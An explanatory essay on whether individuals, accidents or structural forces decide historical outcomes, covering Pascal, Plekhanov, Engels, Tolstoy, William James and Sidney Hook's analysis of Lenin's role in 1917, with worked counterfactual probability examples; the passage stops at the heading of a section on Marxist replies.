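# Individuals, Accidents and Structural Forces: What Decides Major Historical Outcomes

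## What it means to call an outcome contingent or inevitable

Historians, philosophers and political scientists have long disagreed about what decides major historical outcomes. Some attribute them mostly to particular people and to accidents, such as a monarch's illness or an assassin's good aim. Others attribute them mostly to structural forces, which are lasting conditions that constrain whoever acts, such as technology, class relations, geography or the distribution of power. They think much the same thing would have happened with other people in charge. The debate began over wars, revolutions and the fall of states, and now extends to the AI industry.

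A famous example comes from the *Pensées*, the notes that the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal left unfinished when he died in 1662. Pascal wrote that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the whole face of the world would have changed. He was writing about human vanity and how love can begin with something trivial and end by moving armies, but later readers took the remark as a puzzle about causes. Mark Antony, who governed the eastern half of Rome's territories, allied himself with Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt, and lost the war that followed to his rival Octavian, who became the first Roman emperor. The puzzle is whether the war would have happened, or Octavian would have become emperor, if Antony had not found Cleopatra attractive.

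People who argue about whether an outcome was contingent or inevitable are often arguing about different questions. Pascal claimed that the world would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. One critic says that the Roman Republic was doomed anyway. Another says that her nose had its own causes, so it could not have been shorter. A third says that nobody could have foreseen any of it when she was born, which is true but doesn't contradict Pascal.

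The critic who points out that the nose had causes is appealing to causal determinism, the thesis that the complete earlier state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything later. The one who thinks the Republic was doomed is claiming that its fall was robust, meaning that it would have happened from a wide range of starting points. Historians usually call such an outcome "inevitable". An outcome is contingent if some small or accidental earlier difference would have changed it. The remark about the cradle concerns predictability, or what somebody could have known beforehand.

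An event can be determined without being predictable. The philosopher W. H. Dray (1967) explained in *Determinism in History* that determinism requires only that every event have sufficient conditions, whether or not anyone knows them. He cites Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict events that depend on knowledge people have yet to acquire, because one of their conditions is still unknown. Popper did not think this counted against determinism, and Dray agrees. Chance, in the historian's usual sense, does not count against it either. J. B. Bury attributed the barbarians' entry into the Roman Empire to a series of coincidences, but each of them had its own causes.

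Predictability is also distinct from robustness. A combination lock opens at only one setting out of thousands, so whether it opens is extremely sensitive to the setting, yet its owner can easily predict the result. Conversely, nearly every path might lead to the same result while nobody alive has the theory needed to predict it.

The most common mistake is probably to think that explaining an outcome shows it was inevitable. *Notes on Ernest Nagel's Philosophy of History* quotes J. R. Lucas, who thought that historians become determinists of a sort because explaining why an event happened feels like explaining why it had to happen.

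### Necessity and contingency as matters of degree

In *Historical Contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed a definition that avoids this mistake. She called an outcome contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to changes in initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is not.

Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, distinguishes necessary from contingent causes by combining a cause C with a series of background conditions c1, c2, c3 and so on. If the conditions differ from one another and C still leads every time to an event of the same type E, then C is a necessary cause of E. If the conditions are all much alike and C nevertheless leads to a quite different kind of event with each, then C is a contingent cause. Maar's extreme case of necessity is death, which every course of life reaches, but most historical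 events lie somewhere between necessity and contingency.

On this definition, in Ben-Menahem's words, "we can get a high degree of contingency in a perfectly deterministic process". For example, suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 0.2. If two starting numbers differ by one millionth, the gap between them doubles at each step and reaches about half of the whole range after nineteen steps. If the rule instead halves the number, every starting point between 0 and 1 ends up within two millionths of zero after nineteen steps. Both rules are deterministic, but the result depends on the sixth decimal place of the starting number only under doubling.

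This is also why determinism helps forecasters so little, who only ever have approximate knowledge of the present. In *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* (2017), the philosopher of biology John Beatty paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as saying that although the present determines the future, an approximate description of the present does not determine the future even approximately.

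An outcome can be robust without being determined. On the standard account in physics, a single radium atom decays at a random time, yet half of any visible lump will have decayed after about 1,600 years. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* makes the general point that asking whether we were bound to end up where we are means asking whether all or most of the possible paths converge here, and that they may or may not do so in a world with real chance in it.

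Ben-Menahem considers it a merit of her definition that historians can use it without resolving the problem of free will. People who disagree about whether Antony's choice was free or followed from his upbringing and biology can still agree on whether it made a difference. Maar thinks that much of the best-known quarrel over historical inevitability, between Isaiah Berlin and E. H. Carr, comes from confusing causation with necessity.

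This definition is incomplete, though, because any outcome is sensitive to a large enough change (an asteroid strike in 100 BC would have affected Roman politics). Calling an outcome "necessary" therefore means little without a specified range of changes. Maar's version has the same difficulty, since it depends on which conditions count as similar and which results count as sufficiently dissimilar. There may be no fully inevitable outcomes. Bakaiev (2019), in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, doubts that history contains any event that would have stayed the same whatever came before it.

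Structural forces are the usual explanation for a robust outcome, but they can also make an outcome fragile. When two coalitions have had almost equal strength for decades, the balance between them is a structural condition, and it means that a single defection may decide who governs.

### Beatty's two senses of contingency

Writers use "contingent" to mean other things besides sensitivity. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects passages in which it means chance, uniqueness, unpredictability or the free choices of agents. Beatty's classification of the term's meanings is the most useful for history, although he developed it for biology. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), he set out to clarify a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had asked what would happen if the history of life were rewound and run again.

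Beatty found two ideas in Gould. He calls one unpredictability, meaning that evolution may lead to different outcomes from the same starting point. Gould's example was *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal that may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. Many other forms from the same seas died out. If survival depended more on chance than on competition, evolution starting again from the same seas might have eliminated *Pikaia* and left no vertebrates. The label is slightly unfortunate, because the idea concerns what the earlier state is sufficient to bring about, not what anyone knows.

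The other idea is causal dependence, which means that the outcome depends on the starting point. Beatty explains it through its opposite, a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, and its position carries no trace of where it began. Whales, by contrast, still carry traces of their starting point. Like fish, they have no legs, and for similar reasons, but they have the remnants of a pelvis because they descend from four-legged animals.

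Under a definition that combines the two ideas, a sequence is historically contingent if the earlier states were necessary, or strongly necessary, for the outcome but not sufficient for it. In ordinary usage, calling an outcome contingent means that it could have been otherwise. *Spare Thoughts on Contingency* explains that, under the combined definition, it also means that the outcome needed a particular sequence of events.

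Pascal claims only causal dependence, meaning that the Roman world would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been. He does not raise the question of unpredictability, which is whether the same two parents might have had a daughter with a different nose. Beatty, in his later essay, thinks that people skip this question too readily. Simply altering the starting point and tracing what follows does not show how the alteration could have come about, or whether the actual course of events was a matter of luck. A determinist who imagines the past unchanged until the moment something different happens has to suppose a small miracle at that moment.

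A strict determinist must hold that two runs from an identical start never diverge. But determinists can accept a weaker kind of unpredictability, in which a partial description of the start doesn't settle the outcome. Gould was attacking the claim that natural selection alone determines which forms win, and that claim could be false even if the whole state of the world determined everything. Historians nearly always deal with this weaker kind. A starting point described as "the same alliances, the same armies and the same economy" leaves out nearly everything about the people involved.

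### The grain of description

Whether an outcome looks contingent also depends on how specifically one describes it. Maar applies this to Pascal's claim about Cleopatra. Antony's choices as a political leader may well have been very sensitive to his passion for her, so Pascal can be right about those. But many causal chains led towards an event like the fall of the Republic, and Maar thinks no serious historian would attribute it to a love affair.

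Bakaiev makes the same point about the First World War. A war that begins on 28 July 1914 has fewer possible causes than a war between the European powers that begins at some time early in the twentieth century. Imperialism, nationalism and the conflict in the Balkans might have led to a European war in that period by several routes, without determining that it would begin on that day. An event is overdetermined if several causes were present and fewer would have been enough to produce it. He concludes that the more specifically an event is described, the less overdetermined it is.

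### The difference that a person makes

Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016) that we cannot understand what it means for a person to make a difference without counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if some fact had been different. For someone who holds an office, the relevant counterfactual is usually one in which somebody else holds it.

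A person's replaceability is the degree to which their likely substitute would have brought about the same outcome. Maar discusses two cases. Diane Kunz asked whether the United States would have taken over the fighting in Vietnam if John Kennedy had lived and won the 1964 election in place of Lyndon Johnson. She thought it would have, partly because the advisers who reported progress in 1963 were reporting serious trouble a few months later. Mark Almond argued that a more cynical leader than Mikhail Gorbachev would have kept the Soviet Union going for longer. If Kunz and Almond are both right, Johnson was highly replaceable and Gorbachev was not.

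One can write the idea as a subtraction, with the upright bar read as "given":

Difference made = P(outcome | this person) − P(outcome | likely replacement)

In an invented example, Minister A runs the foreign policy of a country that is in dispute with its neighbour over a border province. With A in office, the chance of a war over the province this summer is 60%. Without A, a cautious deputy would have had an 80% chance of getting the post, and a more aggressive rival would have had a 20% chance. The chance of war would have been 5% under the deputy and 30% under the rival. The chance of war under A's likely replacement is the weighted average, 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so A adds 50 percentage points to the chance of war.

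We can also describe the outcome more generally, as a war between the two countries at any time in the next fifteen years. Suppose the underlying rivalry is so severe that, if the summer passes peacefully, there is still a 95% chance of war later in the period, whoever is minister. The chance of war at some point is then 60% + 40% × 0.95 = 98% with A, and 10% + 90% × 0.95 = 95.5% with the replacement.

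| Outcome | With Minister A | With the likely replacement | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over the province this summer | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| War between the two countries within fifteen years | 98% | 95.5% | 2.5 points |

Minister A changes the chance of war this summer by 50 percentage points, but the chance of war sooner or later by only 2.5. The second figure is the first multiplied by the chance that war would not have come later anyway (50 × 0.05). If the rivalry were mild and the chance of a later war only 20%, the same minister with the same temperament would change the chance of war sooner or later by 40 points (50 × 0.8), so a person's importance can't be judged from the person alone.

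A determinist can use these calculations too. Given the complete state of the world, every probability would be 0 or 1. A probability between 0 and 1 measures how often the outcome would follow across all the ways of filling in the details that the description of the situation leaves open.

A person can cause an outcome even when the difference is zero. If A starts a war that the replacement would certainly have started too, A still caused it. An arguer can also skew the argument by describing the outcome too broadly or too narrowly. If the outcome is "a war at some point in human history", every minister is irrelevant. A very narrow description makes the measure itself awkward. If A's 60% chance of war and the replacement's 10% are each spread evenly over a hundred days, the difference for any one day is half a percentage point, although war on that day is still six times as likely under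 A. It is therefore best to define the outcome before arguing about who mattered to it.

### Where the positions part

Those who stress individuals and those who stress structural forces disagree mostly about what to put into a calculation like this one, specifically who would have taken the leader's place. If the process that selects leaders produces similar people each time, the two probabilities will be close together. If an unusual person got through by luck, they may be far apart.

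They also disagree about whether differences grow or fade. The example assumed that a peaceful summer leaves the later chance of war at 95%, but the deputy might use the quiet to negotiate a treaty. If that cut the later chance to 70%, the probability of war within fifteen years would be 73% under the deputy, and the difference A makes would rise from 2.5 percentage points to 25.

People can also disagree, without noticing, about how to describe the outcome. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov allowed that individuals could affect the timing of events and their less significant features. Dray understandably found this kind of ruling arbitrary, because somebody has to decide which features are significant. A fifteen-year delay to a war, for example, is a matter of timing, but it could also spare a child from war for most of their childhood.

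Claims of inevitability also differ in how much choice they leave to the people involved. A historian who calls a defeat inevitable, given the enemy's numbers, the ground and the weather, is often defending the general by claiming that any competent commander would have lost that day. Almond, by contrast, argues that a Soviet general secretary in the 1980s could have declined to reform and stayed in power.

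## The case that structural forces decide outcomes

Karl Marx wrote in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) that "men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please", because they act in circumstances inherited from the past. He was writing about the recent coup in which Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the president of France and a nephew of the emperor Napoleon, had seized full power. In an 1869 preface, Marx explained that he had wanted to show how class struggle in France made it possible for a mediocrity to play the hero. On this view, Louis-Napoleon chose to seize power, but historians need to explain why conditions in France allowed someone like him to succeed.

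Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels argued in *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of January 1894, that economic conditions are decisive. By these he meant how people in a society produce their living and exchange the products, and he included technology, transport and geography. He wrote that politics, law and religion in turn affect the economy (he mentions tariffs) and each other, but that economic necessity "ultimately always asserts itself". He asked Borgius not to weigh each word too carefully, because he had no time to write as exactly as he would for publication.

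Leo Tolstoy reached a similar view of leaders without relying on economics. In the epilogue to *War and Peace* (1869), he described an army as a cone. The soldiers at the base do the fighting, the officers above them fight less and give more orders, and the commander at the tip only gives orders. Most orders are never carried out. Napoleon spent years planning to invade England but never did, then invaded Russia, which he had wanted as an ally. Tolstoy thought that people forget the failed orders, and that historians remember the ones that matched events and conclude that those orders caused the events. He compared a leader to the wave in front of a moving ship, which seems to guide it.

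The French historian Fernand Braudel sorted causes by how quickly they change. *The Mediterranean* (1949), his history of the sea and its peoples in the time of Philip II of Spain, has three parts. The first covers geography, which hardly changes over centuries. The second covers economies, states and social groups, which change over decades or generations. The third covers events such as battles and treaties, which take days or years and which Braudel thought of as foam on the tide. He put Philip's death near the end of the book and wrote that it was not a great event in the history of the Mediterranean.

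The historian Gabriel Monod had used much the same image in the nineteenth century. Georgi Plekhanov quotes him in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898) and partly agrees. But Plekhanov adds that slow economic change periodically forces a society to change its institutions quickly, and that this never happens without people to carry it out.

### Plekhanov's Napoleon

Plekhanov argued against the critic Sainte-Beuve, who had written in 1826 that the French Revolution might have ended in the opposite way if enough small accidents had gone differently. Sainte-Beuve's examples included a brick falling on Robespierre and a bullet hitting Bonaparte. Plekhanov considered what would have happened if the bullet had hit Bonaparte at the battle of Arcole in 1796.

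Plekhanov argues that without Bonaparte, other generals would have fought the Italian campaign, probably with less talent and less brilliant victories, but the Republic would still have won because its soldiers were the best in Europe. He makes a similar argument about the coup of 18 Brumaire (9 November 1799), which made Bonaparte the ruler of France. The bourgeoisie wanted order, and the Directory, the committee then governing the country, couldn't restore it. The politician Sieyès said that this required a "good sword". People thought first of General Joubert and, after he died at the battle of Novi, of Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte. (The English translation has Jourdan dying at Novi, but the Russian original, *К вопросу о роли личности в истории*, has Joubert.) They mentioned Bonaparte only later. If he had died too, Plekhanov argues, they would have put forward another general, since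 France had plenty of energetic and ambitious egoists.

Plekhanov then supposes that this other general was more peaceful than Napoleon and did not turn all of Europe against himself. The general would have died in the Tuileries palace rather than on St Helena, and the Bourbon kings would never have returned to France. The bourgeoisie, its position secure, would have tired of military rule, a liberal movement would have grown, and Louis-Philippe would have taken the throne in perhaps 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. Plekhanov concludes that influential people can change "the individual features of events and some of their particular consequences", but not the general trend.

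That is a large concession, since the individual features here include whether Napoleon's wars happened. Plekhanov also doesn't explain how Louis-Philippe could become king in a scenario where the Bourbons never return to France. Louis-Philippe belonged to a junior branch of the family, and he was living in France in 1830 because the senior branch had come back.

The example combines three arguments. Plekhanov says that another general would have taken Napoleon's place (substitution), that no ruler could have gone against what the bourgeoisie needed (constraint), and that small accidents would not have added up to an opposite result (aggregation). The arguments rest on different assumptions, so any one can fail while the others hold.

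### Substitution

As premises and a conclusion, the substitution argument is:

1. The situation creates a strong demand for somebody to fill a role.
2. If the person who filled it had been missing, somebody else would have filled it.
3. The substitute would have done much the same with it.
4. Therefore the outcome would have been much the same without that person.

Engels made the boldest claim for the second premise. He thought it was pure accident that Napoleon in particular became the military dictator of France, but that without him a substitute, "good or bad", would have been found in the long run. He argued that such a man had always been found when he became necessary, and gave Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell as examples. He applied the argument to Marx too, because other historians had been approaching Marx's theory.

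The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1943) found this absurd in *The Hero in History*. He recalled that William James had asked Herbert Spencer in 1880 whether another mother in Stratford would have had to produce a duplicate Shakespeare if the first had died in infancy. Hook thought Engels had in effect answered yes, allowing only that the duplicate might be a little better or worse.

Engels treats a social need as sufficient to produce the person who meets it. Hook raised a serious objection when he asked what guarantees that such a person will appear. Engels's list of great men doesn't answer him, because it includes only cases where someone did. Plekhanov's own essay describes a case where the need went unmet. France badly needed competent generals in the Seven Years' War (1756–63), but the Prince de Soubise kept his command after shameful defeats because Madame de Pompadour, the king's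 mistress, protected him.

*The Philosophy of History and Necessity* (A.A.B., 1943), a Marxist review of Hook, shifted the question to economic stages and argued that they follow one another regardless of who is alive. In its view, feudalism would have followed the Roman Empire with or without the Germanic invasions. It cited the historian Fustel de Coulanges, who had found that the agricultural features of the medieval manor already existed under the Empire. If he was right, that is a decent reason to think feudalism would have emerged without the invasions, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have taken Napoleon's place.

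Plekhanov has a better reply, written 45 years before Hook's book. He argues that society has a great deal of talent it never uses, so it doesn't have to create talent when the need arises. In 1789 several of Napoleon's future marshals and fellow generals were sergeants or junior officers. Others were civilians: Augereau taught fencing, Lannes was a dyer, Gouvion Saint-Cyr was an actor and Bessières was a barber. By Plekhanov's account, only one commoner reached the rank of lieutenant-general under Louis XV. If the old order had lasted until his own day, he says, nobody would have guessed that these men had military ability. The same argument explains Soubise, since France in the 1750s probably had able soldiers but kept most of them out of high command.

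Plekhanov adds that an "optical illusion" makes us underestimate how many people could have taken a leader's place. Once Napoleon held power, no other general could show what he would have done with it. We then credit Napoleon personally with all the power that French society had put behind him.

This answers Hook when many people could do the job. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one of twenty is suitable is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With only three candidates, it is 27%. Revolutionary France may have had many potential generals, but Elizabethan England surely had few people who could have written *Hamlet*. Plekhanov partly accepts this, saying that if Raphael, Michelangelo and Leonardo had all died as infants, Italian art would have been less perfect but would have developed in the same direction.

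Timing matters too. Engels promised a substitute only "in the long run", which is little use to an army facing battle next week.

The third premise is the weakest. Someone else in Napoleon's place might not have done what he did, and Plekhanov himself imagines a substitute who keeps the peace. He also states the exact condition for substitution, in a passage about whether people who believe in inevitability have any reason to act. Suppose an event will happen once a sum of circumstances S is complete, and S includes my own efforts, a. If I do nothing, the sum is only S − a. If someone else contributes efforts b equal to a, S is complete again and the event happens on time. If I am capable and nobody replaces me, Plekhanov admits, the event may come later or less fully, or "may not take place at all". Whether someone is replaceable therefore has to be established case by case, and can't be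 inferred from a general belief in historical necessity.

### Constraint

The constraint argument does without a similar replacement:

1. Leaders can carry out only what resources, institutions and other people's cooperation allow.
2. In this situation, every workable choice led to the same kind of outcome.
3. Therefore any leader, however unusual, would have ended up with that kind of outcome.

Plekhanov's best example is Mirabeau, the orator who wanted to keep a constitutional monarchy and died in 1791. Plekhanov accepts that Mirabeau's party would have held out longer if he had lived. But his influence depended on the confidence of the people, who were turning towards a republic. They would have dropped him as soon as they saw that he opposed it, so he could have kept his influence only by not using it to defend the monarchy. Historians can test this mechanism against evidence of how far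 Mirabeau's support depended on his views.

Other cases are less impressive. The German historian Karl Lamprecht, whom Plekhanov quotes, pointed out that even Bismarck could not have returned Germany to an economy without money. But no chancellor was likely to try, so this constraint left all the serious options open.

Constraints are necessary conditions, but people easily mistake them for sufficient ones. *Determinism in History* cites a well-known slip by Engels, who argued that because people can't engage in politics, science or art without the material means of life, those means determine their politics, science and art. A painter needs to eat, but her food doesn't determine what she paints. The second premise therefore needs separate evidence. Showing that a leader had few choices isn't enough, because even two choices can lead to very different outcomes.

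Plekhanov also gives an example of this. In August 1761 Russian and Austrian armies surrounded Frederick the Great of Prussia in Silesia. The Russian commander, Buturlin, could have attacked, but after facing Frederick for twenty days he withdrew most of his troops. A few months later the Russian empress died, and her successor, who admired Frederick, refused to continue the war. Plekhanov thinks that if the more resolute Suvorov had been in command, "the history of Prussia might have taken a different course".

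He still takes this to support the structural view, because social conditions determine how much any individual can do. If the king's cook or groom had shared Louis XV's weakness for women, it would have made no difference to France. The king's weakness mattered because of how France was organised, which also left the public with no means of forcing Pompadour to drop Soubise. This is a good point, but absolute monarchy is a structural condition that leaves a great deal to the monarch's character. The argument therefore explains why Louis could make a difference, but doesn't support the conclusion that he made none.

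### Aggregation

The aggregation argument concerns large numbers of people or long periods:

1. A large outcome is the combined result of many separate actions.
2. Each action may depart from the general trend, but the departures are small and have unrelated causes.
3. Departures in opposite directions cancel.
4. Therefore the combined result stays close to the trend.

Engels compared historical development to a curve on a graph. He argued that individual accidents make the curve zigzag, more so in art or philosophy than in economic life, but that the longer the period and the wider the field, the more nearly the curve's axis runs parallel to that of economic development. Tolstoy similarly wanted historians to add up the tiny inclinations of everyone involved, as calculus adds up infinitely small quantities, instead of following a few commanders.

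The mathematics works if the departures really are independent. Suppose each of 10,000 people departs from the trend by about one unit, in a random direction. The average departure will typically be about 1/√10,000, or one hundredth of a unit. If the departures are correlated, the typical size of the average is instead

√((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.04, the average is typically off by 0.2 units, twenty times as much, and adding more people hardly reduces it. People who read the same newspaper or obey the same general are correlated in this way. Tolstoy's cone is awkward for him here, because when a commander orders a retreat, everyone below him departs from the trend in the same direction.

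Individual departures are even less likely to cancel out when they reinforce one another than when they are merely correlated. In a bank run, each withdrawal makes other depositors more likely to withdraw. If each withdrawal causes an average of 0.5 more, one extra withdrawal leads to two in total, counting itself. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is ten. If the average is one or more, the run can go on until the bank has no money left. A small departure therefore grows, and it can grow further when there are more depositors.

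Even independent departures may not cancel in the sense Engels needs. Suppose a country's growth differs from the trend by about one percentage point each year, at random. Over a century, the average yearly difference shrinks to about a tenth of a point, but the accumulated difference grows to about ten points. Something has to push against the departures to bring the country back to where it would have been. Competition might do this, since countries that fall behind often copy the leaders or lose to them. A.A.B. relies on this when he says that the Muslim conquests set Europe back but the more advanced economy eventually won. In the same passage, he repeats Marx's view that irrigation states in Asia stagnated for thousands of years. If so, the correction can take that long.

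### Fixing the date and the description

The structural view is hard to disprove when its holders don't say what they expect or by when. Plekhanov argues that if a brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, his party might have fallen some months earlier than it did, or somewhat later if his Terror had hastened its fall, but it "certainly would have fallen." His reason is that the part of the population behind the party was not ready to hold power for long. But he doesn't say how long, so a fall at any date would have fit his claim.

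His account of art is similarly hard to test. He says the early deaths of talented people can prevent a trend from finding expression only if the trend is "too shallow to produce new talent". Unless somebody can measure a trend's depth beforehand, no case could count against him, because he can call the trend deep if new artists appear and shallow if they don't. Engels's claim about great men has the same defect if the only evidence that a Napoleon was necessary is that one appeared.

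A.A.B. accepted that Marxists had to be tested by results, and asked whether society had moved in the direction Marx predicted. But he said communism would come "tomorrow" without giving a date, so its failure to arrive could never prove the prediction wrong. *Determinism in History* explains Karl Popper's distinction between a law, which states what follows whenever certain conditions hold, and a trend, which only describes what has happened so far. Extending a trend is a guess unless we know which conditions keep it going, and A.A.B.'s argument does not identify them.

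A structural claim can be made specific enough to test. One example is the claim that if Napoleon had died in 1796, another general would have ruled France by 1804. Historians could look for evidence in the army's strength and the plans of the other candidates for power. The claim that France would sooner or later have had a government that suited its bourgeoisie is much harder to refute. Plekhanov makes a good case for something like the first claim, but then often writes as though he had shown that nothing important depended on Napoleon.

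How the outcome is described matters just as much. Plekhanov's test is whether the Revolution's final outcome would have been the "opposite" of the actual one, but most alternative outcomes are not opposites. He also counts much of the difference between Napoleon and a peaceful general among the individual features of events. Yet Engels, in the same letter to Borgius, describes the apathy of the German lower middle class as one of the greatest obstacles to Germany's economic recovery after 1640, and says that nothing shook it until the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars. If Engels is right, a more peaceful general in Napoleon's place might have changed Germany's economic history.

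## The case that individuals decide outcomes

The Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle said in his 1840 lectures on heroes that "the history of the world is but the biography of great men". According to EBSCO's summary, he believed that naturally gifted people take charge when others need them most, and that lesser people should follow their example. This belief was close to a faith for Carlyle, but he did not always keep to it. Times Higher Education's *Masters or slaves of their time?* notes that he named the hunger, nakedness and oppression of 25 million people as the prime cause of the French Revolution.

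The American philosopher William James made a better argument in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), a reply to the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer had said that a great man either comes from God or is a product of his society like everything else in it. If he is a product, society has to make him before he can remake it, so the real causes of what he does are the conditions that produced him. James compared this to explaining a sparrow's death by the Milky Way when a boy had killed it with a stone. Even if the whole history of the world had predestined the throw, James argued, anyone who studied that history to explain the death would overlook the boy.

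James then borrowed Darwin's distinction between the causes that make an animal differ from its parents and the causes that preserve the difference. Earlier naturalists had thought that tall trees gave the giraffe its long neck by making it stretch. In Darwin's account, trees help a long-necked giraffe survive, but the long neck first appears because of hidden events in the egg or embryo that have nothing to do with trees. Similarly, James thought, society adopts or rejects a genius but does not cause him to be born, since the same parents, in the same circumstances, may have a genius and then a dunce. If society adopts the genius, he changes it. One of James's examples was Robert Clive, who tried to shoot himself as a young man in Madras and later won much of India for the East India Company. James doubted that England would have had its imperial ideal if Clive had killed himself.

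This is a good answer to Spencer, but it doesn't yet show that great men matter. Mutations in insects arise regardless of what farmers spray, yet resistance to a common insecticide appears repeatedly because there are so many insects that some are likely to have the right mutation. If capable generals were as plentiful as Plekhanov thought, society could likewise find one whenever it needed one, even though it hadn't produced any of them to meet that need.

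James therefore also needs the premise that the environment leaves several results open. He supports it with the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace's observation that Borneo and New Guinea have much the same climate and forests but very different animals. In politics, he says, one could have predicted that Italy and Germany would unite if somebody started the process. But nobody could have predicted that each would unite under one dominant state instead of as a federation, because that depended on Cavour, Bismarck and Napoleon III all holding power at the same time.

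James also replies to the argument that circumstances constrain leaders. He agrees that they do, and that John Stuart Mill would have died unknown in the tenth century. But he thinks that when a genius doesn't fit his surroundings, it is usually because an earlier genius pushed the community in another direction. After Voltaire, for example, nobody could have led France on a crusade. If he is right, structural forces are partly the result of what earlier individuals did, although that can hardly be true of physical geography such as mountains and harbours.

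James's weakest case is Sardinia, which had good harbours and mineral wealth but a much duller history than Sicily. He says this was "simply because" nobody was born there with enough patriotism and ability to rouse the islanders. His only evidence is that the islanders were not roused. Plekhanov's claim that deep artistic trends always find their artists has the same fault.

### Hook's eventful and event-making individuals

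Hook, a follower of the philosopher John Dewey, makes the case more precisely in *The Hero in History*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sidney Hook* describes his move from supporting Marxism in the 1930s to leading opposition to communism. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sidney Hook*, he argued that one person can determine which way a society goes when it stands at a crossroads, though he did not think individuals are always decisive.

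Hook calls a person eventful if later developments would have taken a quite different course without their actions. An event-making person is an eventful person whose actions are the result of "outstanding capacities of intelligence, will, and character rather than of accidents of position".

Hook's example of a merely eventful person is the boy in the Dutch story who plugs a hole in a dike with his finger until help comes. He saves the town, but nearly any passing child could have done the same. Hook puts Constantine in the same class. Constantine's adoption of Christianity mattered because he was the Roman emperor. The Spectator's *Analysis of the Hero* (1945), a review by Richard Rumbold, explains that he promoted the religion for imperial reasons and had neither the moral stature nor the vision of a hero.

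The definitions imply two tests:

1. Would events have taken a quite different course if the person had not acted?
2. Did the act depend on unusual ability, or would holding the position have been enough?

Columbus passes only the test of ability. He risked his life on an idea, but Hook thought Europeans would have found America without him. The Portuguese navigator Cabral did reach Brazil in 1500 while sailing for India. Rumbold wanted to add a category for people like the German president Paul von Hindenburg and the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, whose contemporaries treated them as heroes although their conduct was the opposite of heroic.

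Hook's scheme puts the boy at the dike, whom anyone could have replaced, in the same class as people who were irreplaceable because they had an odd preference and a powerful job. Constantine may be one of them, since another emperor might well have left Christianity alone. Peter III of Russia is a clearer case. He took his country out of the Seven Years' War because he admired Frederick the Great. That admiration took no talent, but an emperor with ordinary Russian loyalties would probably have gone on fighting.

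### Lenin in 1917

Hook's main test case was Lenin. Hook treated the February 1917 revolution, which overthrew the tsar, as inevitable, but not the October revolution, in which the Bolsheviks took power from the Provisional Government. To show that Lenin was event-making, Hook had to establish that Russia could have taken other courses in 1917, that the Bolsheviks would have taken one of them without Lenin, and that nobody else could have changed their minds.

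The evidence about the Bolshevik party before April is fairly strong, though much of it comes from Leon Trotsky, who organised the October rising and later lost a struggle for power to Stalin. Lenin was in Switzerland when the tsar fell. Stalin reached Petrograd, the capital, on 12 March by the old Russian calendar, and Lenin arrived on 3 April. Trotsky describes the party as chaotic during those 22 days, and quotes a Bolshevik from Saratov who recalled that nobody knew its slogans. The party's newspaper, under Stalin and Lev Kamenev, offered the Provisional Government conditional support.

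Lenin opposed any support for the government and wanted to transfer power to the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. He said at first that he was speaking only for himself. According to an account quoted by Tony Cliff, a Marxist biographer of Lenin, only Alexandra Kollontai spoke up for him, and she was met with laughter and mockery. On 4 April he presented his views to a party conference in the document now called the April Theses. Within about a month he had won over most of the party.

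Lenin had to persuade his party again in the autumn. Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, counts 111 days, from 6 July to 25 October, when Lenin was in hiding and could seldom meet even members of the Central Committee. Lenin wrote letters demanding an insurrection and once threatened to resign. On 10 October the committee voted for a rising by ten to two, with Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev against. Trotsky, in *The Stalin School of Falsification*, lists Rykov, Kalinin and Lunacharsky among their allies outside the meeting, who argued that a rising was premature and could only lead to defeat. After it succeeded, the same group argued that the party couldn't keep power without a coalition.

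Trotsky was the obvious substitute for Lenin, since he already believed that Russian workers should take power. But he was in a Canadian internment camp when he learned of Lenin's arrival from American newspapers, as he recalls in *Lenin*. He reached Petrograd a month after Lenin and did not formally join the Bolsheviks until the summer, so he had no standing in April to reverse the policy of a party he had spent years quarrelling with.

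Some historians now doubt that Lenin had to change the party's position much. Weekly Worker's *Different perspectives, different objectives* reports that Lars Lih and Jack Conrad reject the traditional account because they see no significant difference between Lenin's earlier programme and Trotsky's. Weekly Worker's *Thirteen to two* challenges the often repeated story that the Petrograd Bolsheviks rejected Lenin's theses by 13 votes to 2, and says the anecdote probably does more to support the traditional account than any serious argument. Lenin may have succeeded quickly because he was extraordinarily persuasive or because the party already nearly agreed with him.

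Even if Lih and Conrad are right about April, Lenin may still have been decisive in October. Suppose, with invented figures, that without Lenin the party had a 50% chance of turning against the Provisional Government in time, and then a 30% chance of overruling the opponents of a rising. The chance of the October rising would have been 15%. If the party was already close to Lenin's position, the first figure might be 90%, but the overall chance would still be only 27%. So Hook's case depends more on the autumn quarrel than on the more famous one in spring.

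The strength of Hook's argument also depends on what counts as the outcome. The Provisional Government was weak and would probably have been replaced before long even without Lenin. A coalition of socialist parties is a reasonable guess for its replacement, since the Bolsheviks who opposed the rising wanted one. Hook therefore has a much stronger case that Lenin was necessary for a Bolshevik government than that he was necessary for the Provisional Government's fall.

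### The Marxist replies

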